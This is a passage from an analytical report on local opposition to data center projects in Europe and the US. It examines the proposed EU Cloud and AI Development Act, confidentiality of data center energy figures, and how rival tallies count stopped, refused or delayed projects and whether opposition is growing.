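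Thorne and colleagues similarly complain that the Commission hasn't justified the tripling. The Act would require the Commission to monitor available capacity, demand and the gap between them. That is useful, but the target would be more convincing if the Commission had regularly published such figures before choosing it. Demand for AI has grown fast enough to make a shortage plausible, but it is much harder to tell whether that justifies tripling capacity rather than doubling it.

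The objection about American companies is stronger because it follows from the proposal. The articles on acceleration zones don't restrict who owns a data center, so Microsoft or Vantage could use the faster permits just as a European company could. The Commission could also designate "strategic projects" anywhere in the EU, which would qualify for EU funding. These must meet two of five criteria, such as helping to stabilize the grid or using European-designed chips, but none of the five requires European ownership. Faster building could therefore add data centers without making Europe less dependent on American companies.

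The Commission deals with ownership mainly in another part of the Act, which covers the cloud services public bodies may buy. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report published by the digital policy think tank Open Future, concludes that these rules are more likely to "preserve the status quo" than to help a European alternative grow. According to the European Parliament's briefing, critics outside the EU fear losing access to the European cloud market and consider the proposal discriminatory. Both criticisms could be partly right if the rules burden foreign companies without doing much for European ones.

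The proposal runs against public opinion on local control, since large majorities in the YouGov poll wanted local communities to have a vote. A national government can weigh wider benefits, but if residents feel that a zone was imposed on them, they may fight it in court instead, and developers wouldn't save much time.

### Figures the public can't see

Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report figures such as their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable power to an EU database. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires this information to be public except where the law protects business secrets. But the Commission's 2024 regulation on the database keeps each data center's figures confidential, so the public sees only totals.

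The secrecy undermines one of the purposes of reporting. In its memorandum on the Act, the Commission says the directive encourages efficiency only through transparency and reputation. A company's reputation can't suffer if outsiders don't know that its data center is wasteful. The Act would also have governments use indicators from the same database to set requirements in acceleration zones, but people living next to a zone couldn't check how a particular data center performed.

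The legal challenge to the clause relies on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people the right to environmental information held by public authorities. An authority may refuse a request to protect commercial secrets, but it must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. It can't use the exception to withhold emissions information relevant to protecting the environment. A clause that makes every figure confidential in advance leaves authorities little room to weigh the public interest.

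Operators can argue that a competitor could use detailed figures to work out how full a data center is or how much it costs to run. A court might also decide that electricity use isn't information on emissions, since the emissions come from power stations elsewhere. Exhaust from on-site diesel generators would be harder to exclude from that category. The challengers' best argument is probably that neighbors have a strong interest in figures such as annual water use, which reveal little about a company's business.

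Rules on disclosure and ratings proposed in September 2026 could change what people can find out about data centers. A rating would let a council compare data centers, but the council would still need the underlying figures, because an efficient 200 MW campus can earn a good rating and still take more power or water than a town can spare.

Secrecy makes it harder for a council to check a developer's promises. In Groß-Gerau, the best evidence of what to expect would have been the actual energy and water use of Vantage's other campuses near Frankfurt. A council can ask for such figures during negotiations but has to trust the ones it is given. In Edinburgh, the emissions estimate was only a forecast, and campaigners found it only because the developer had submitted it for planning permission.

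Outsiders can count refusals fairly easily because council votes are public. It is much harder for them to find out how many data centers a country has, how large they are and how many more companies are quietly planning. The EU database could show the number and size of operating data centers if the public could see its entries. It wouldn't cover projects that companies discuss in private and drop before they apply, which may include some of the opponents' earliest successes.

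## How many projects are stopped, and is the number growing

There is no reliable public count of the data center projects that opponents have stopped in Europe. The US has at least four counts for 2026. Two differ by a factor of two for the same three months, but most show a steep rise. The best figure for Europe is $41.85 billion for delayed and canceled projects combined, with no dates given.

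### The rival tallies

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reported in *Q1 2026* that local opposition had blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in early 2026. Some of these projects may still go ahead. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gave a much lower total for the next quarter. Data Center Watch had also published a figure for the second quarter of 2025.

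Two other American tallies leave out delays. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that stopped because of community opposition, as Johnson reported in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Heatmap Pro, the market intelligence service of the news site Heatmap, looks for cancellations by surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. The site published its totals in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). STL Partners, the consultancy that analyzed the reasons behind 50 disputes, added up the investment affected in Europe and the US.

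| Tally | Region | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryce | US | 2024 | Rejections and restrictions | 9 |
| | US | 2025 | | 49 |
| | US | January to mid-May 2026 | | 89 |
| Data Center Watch | US | Second quarter of 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed | $98 billion |
| | US | First quarter of 2026 | | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| | US | Second quarter of 2026 | | 45 projects, $68 billion |
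| Relae | US | Third quarter of 2026 | Projects stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap | US | Third quarter of 2026 | Projects canceled | $130 billion |
| | US | January to September 2026 | | $260 billion |
| STL Partners | US | No dates given | Projects delayed or canceled | $76.75 billion |
| | Europe | No dates given | | $41.85 billion |

The amounts are easy to confuse because $130 billion appears twice, for different quarters and different things. Heatmap's total for the first half of 2026 also works out to $130 billion, while Data Center Watch's is $198 billion. The difference makes sense because only Data Center Watch includes delays.

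The gap between Heatmap and Relae in the third quarter is harder to explain, because both claim to count projects that local opposition ended. Only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment, so each compiler has to estimate the rest or leave it out. One huge campus that Relae missed could also account for much of the difference. Heatmap thinks even its own total is too low, partly because it excludes some projects that a state moratorium in Texas has stalled.

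Of Relae's 16 projects, seven were formally denied, four were ended by zoning bans and five were withdrawn by developers, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Bryce wrote in The Spectator in May that his rejection numbers for 2026 exclude withdrawals, so he would count at most 11 of these projects. Yet he counts nearly 60 rejections a quarter for early 2026. The two counts cover different quarters, but much of the gap probably consists of moratoriums and other restrictions that didn't end any particular project.

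STL Partners probably did its research in the second half of 2025, before the votes in Groß-Gerau and Edinburgh, although The News International reported the figures in October 2026 as if they were current. STL's article mentions that the government had overruled the council at Abbots Langley, which happened in May 2025. But it still describes the Dublin grid halt as possibly lasting until 2028, and the Irish regulator ended that halt in December 2025. STL also seems to have missed many cases, since its US total is smaller than Data Center Watch's for a single quarter of 2025.

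Some of STL Partners' examples are weak evidence of opposition. Google abandoned a project in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, after doubts about the power supply. STL Partners lists Digital Reef's campus in North Ockendon because of a long consultation, but the council there is working with the developer. If the $41.85 billion includes projects like these, opponents have stopped considerably less than that.

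Readers can't easily check most of these totals. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and STL Partners published only the totals and a few examples. But anyone can search Bryce's database for free.

### Eight cases under three rules

A compiler's definition can change the total as much as the thoroughness of the search. This table applies three possible rules to seven projects and one grid restriction from the earlier sections:

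| Case | Finally stopped | Ever formally refused | Any refusal, delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groß-Gerau | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edinburgh | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Grange Castle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dublin grid halt | No | No | Yes |
| Zeewolde | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abbots Langley | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woodlands Park, Iver | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Talavera | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **8** |

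The same events give a total of three, five or eight, depending on the counting rule. The projects that meet the strictest rule are not all refusals. Zeewolde is missing from the second column because no authority refused Meta permission, so a list of formal refusals would omit one of the opponents' biggest wins in Europe.

Several of the answers are debatable. Groß-Gerau's council refused to negotiate but never received an application, so a strict compiler might leave it out of the second column. Google could apply again at Grange Castle. At Iver, a minister refused the first plan and the council refused a smaller one, so counting decisions would give six refusals from five sites. The Dublin halt is one entry in the last column, though it may have kept out dozens of data centers.

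These eight cases were chosen because each illustrates a different way for a project to stop, stall or survive, so three out of eight does not measure the opponents' overall success rate. A random sample would include many data centers that councils approved without much argument.

### What to compare the refusals with

A count of refusals means little without a count of all the projects that companies have announced, applied for or started to build.

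In May 2026 Bryce compared his count of 89 US rejections and restrictions with the 769 data centers under construction in the country. He was answering a friend who worried that the US would lose the AI race to China. He didn't call the comparison a rate, but readers may well divide one number by the other and conclude that American communities turn down about 12 percent of projects.

Comparing the 89 decisions with the 769 projects would be a mistake, because the 769 have already passed the stage at which the rejected projects failed. Many of the 769 probably got permission in 2024 or 2025, while the 89 decisions all date from the first months of 2026. Some of the 89 are also moratoriums rather than decisions on a particular project.

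If councils refused 89 of 1,000 applications in those months, the refusal rate would be about 9 percent. If they decided only 200 applications, 89 refusals would be about 45 percent. The number of data centers under construction could be 769 in both cases, since it depends mostly on what councils approved earlier.

Measuring the real rate would require listing every project proposed in a given period and following each one until the authorities approved or refused it, or the developer gave up. Two American figures cover only some projects. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. According to TechSpot, the 45 projects in Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects it had begun to track in that period. Both shares are probably much higher than the rate for all projects, because Heatmap's leaves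 out data centers that nobody fought, and Data Center Watch, which studies opposition, is likely to notice contested projects first.

Europe now has a usable count of planned data centers, at roughly 800. It comes from a year-long investigation by the journalism organization Investigate Europe and its partners, whose results Schmidt and Joyner published on 3 December 2026 in *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*. The investigation covered about 2,900 existing and planned data centers in 32 countries, using planning documents, operators' statements, commercial data and satellite images.

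A European count of refusals to compare with the 800 planned projects is missing. One refusal would equal 0.125 percent of the 800, and 40 would equal 5 percent. Even with a good count, the comparison would need adjusting. "Planned" probably covers some projects that no company has applied to build, and Schmidt and Joyner don't expect all of them to be completed. The 800 presumably also exclude projects that councils have already refused, so anyone calculating the share would have to add those back.

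### Is the opposition growing?

The number of stopped projects is almost certainly growing in the US. Bryce had found 89 cases for 2026 by mid-May. At that pace the year's total would reach about 235, nearly five times the 49 he found for 2025. Late entries explain some of the increase. In February he had found only six US rejections since 1 January, but by April he had more for 2026 than for all of 2025, so some of the additions must be January and February decisions that he learned about later. As the list becomes better known, readers probably also send him more tips about recent votes than about old ones.

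But late entries could explain the whole rise only if he had missed about four out of five cases in 2025. That seems unlikely, since he guessed that his global renewable list might be 20 or 30 percent short.

Growth in the number of proposals doesn't easily explain the rise either. Big technology companies' spending seems to have roughly doubled, from the $375 billion Bryce cited for 2025 to the more than $800 billion Heatmap expects for 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same companies or costs. If the number of projects had risen in line with spending and communities had kept rejecting the same share, rejections would have only about doubled.

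Relae and Heatmap used different methods and also found a rise. Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap found that developers canceled more investment in that quarter than in all of 2025.

Data Center Watch's figures are less consistent. It counted $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025 and $68 billion a year later, a fall of about 30 percent. It also described the $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 as roughly equal to all of 2025, which would mean that the second quarter of 2025 accounted for most of that year's total. A few very large campuses can change the dollar total that much, so the number of projects is a better guide to the trend. That number also fell, from 75 in the first quarter of 2026 to 45 in the second.

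The number of opposition groups is hard to interpret as well. Fortune reported that it rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. By the next quarter's report it was 843, according to TechSpot. It's more likely that the researchers found many existing groups at once than that people founded more than 400 in three months and then almost stopped.

The number of refusals could fall even as opposition grows. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some state and local governments now adopt moratoriums and other restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. If developers then look elsewhere, councils have no applications to refuse, as probably happened during the Dublin halt.

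Nobody has published a comparable series of yearly counts for Europe, so the claim of growth rests on weaker evidence. Refusals would probably rise even if attitudes hadn't changed, because developers are planning more capacity. The development pipeline in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by more than 25 percent in 2025, to almost 15 gigawatts, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in TechCentral.ie. If authorities refused a constant share of projects, refusals would also rise by about a quarter. The number of refusals would then be growing, but that wouldn't show that Europeans had become more hostile to the average project.

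Growing press coverage can also make refusals appear to rise. STL Partners found that mentions of data centers were doubling every year in outlets such as the Financial Times. A compiler who works from news stories will find more refusals when journalists take more interest in them. The effect is probably stronger in Europe than in the US, because a small team may miss a local vote until the national or English-language press reports it.

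Some refused projects move elsewhere. In and around Frankfurt, grid limits and rezoning by some municipalities have led developers to relocate, according to a report by the property firm CBRE, summarized in w.media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums*. Frankfurt's data center capacity still grew by 23 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, reaching 1.2 gigawatts. If one town refuses a data center and the next accepts it, the refusal has kept the project out of the first town but only delayed its construction.

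Delays are the least reliable measure of opposition because they have so many other causes. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to complete 140 data centers that year, with a combined capacity of 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that 30 to 50 percent of them, or 42 to 70 projects, would be late. Sightline's database listed only nine cancellations at the time. The firm blamed the delays on a shortage of power and grid equipment as well as community opposition.

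Sightline also based its estimate partly on visible signs of construction. Axios reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no such signs, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The lack of construction is good evidence that a project is late, but it doesn't show whether the developer was waiting for a transformer or a council vote, or had announced an opening date that was never realistic.

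Power is probably an even more common cause of delay in Europe. A survey of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the UK, published by the law firm Slaughter and May, found that access to power was the greatest constraint on data centers in all seven. Any European tally that includes delays will therefore grow as grids run out of capacity, even if opposition doesn't increase.

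The protests of November 2026 are better evidence that opposition in Europe is growing. Ireland held its first national march against data centers. In Warsaw, demonstrators gathered outside parliament, and residents of nearby Piaseczno collected signatures for a pause in permit applications for hyperscale data centers, according to Xinhua. One campaigner there said residents had learned of a project only when the fences went up and the excavators arrived. Late entries and better record-keeping don't easily explain a first protest, although the campaign's organizers did coordinate the timing. Bryce's word "growing" is probably right for Europe too, although the list of refusals doesn't show it.

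### Is it as fierce as in the US?

Of these compilers, only STL Partners has published totals for both Europe and the US. Its European total is about 55 percent of its US total. On that measure, Bryce's "just as fierce" looks like an exaggeration.

But companies are building far more data centers in the US. Aterio puts capacity under construction there at 58 gigawatts, while Cushman & Wakefield puts it at around 2.5 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to TechCentral.ie. Europe therefore had more than half as much disrupted investment as the US but less than a twentieth as much construction. Relative to the amount of construction, opponents in Europe would seem much more effective.

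That comparison shows why the smaller European total doesn't refute Bryce's claim, but it is too rough to confirm it. Aterio may count the full planned size of each campus, while Cushman & Wakefield may count only the buildings now under construction. Europe's construction figure is also low partly because of power shortages and slow permits. If STL Partners missed more projects in the US than in Europe, the American share is too small.

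The US seems to be ahead if "fierce" refers to protest and political pressure. Data Center Watch has found opposition groups in every state except Hawaii, and one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, according to TechSpot. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. They proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch. The group, which began covering Europe this year, says the US "has generally been at the forefront" of a trend that is spreading worldwide.

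The News International reported that Olivier Darmouni, a professor at the business school HEC Paris, thinks Europe could react strongly because it is densely populated and American companies run so many of its data centers. His forecast is reasonable, and the Amsterdam occupation fits it, but he wasn't measuring current opposition.

Europe was first to set binding national limits. The Irish regulator restricted grid connections in 2021, and the Dutch government banned most hyperscale sites in 2022, four years before Maine's close vote. Full grids and scarce land contributed to those limits at least as much as public anger did, so the limits are better evidence of how hard it is to build in Europe than of how strongly Europeans object.
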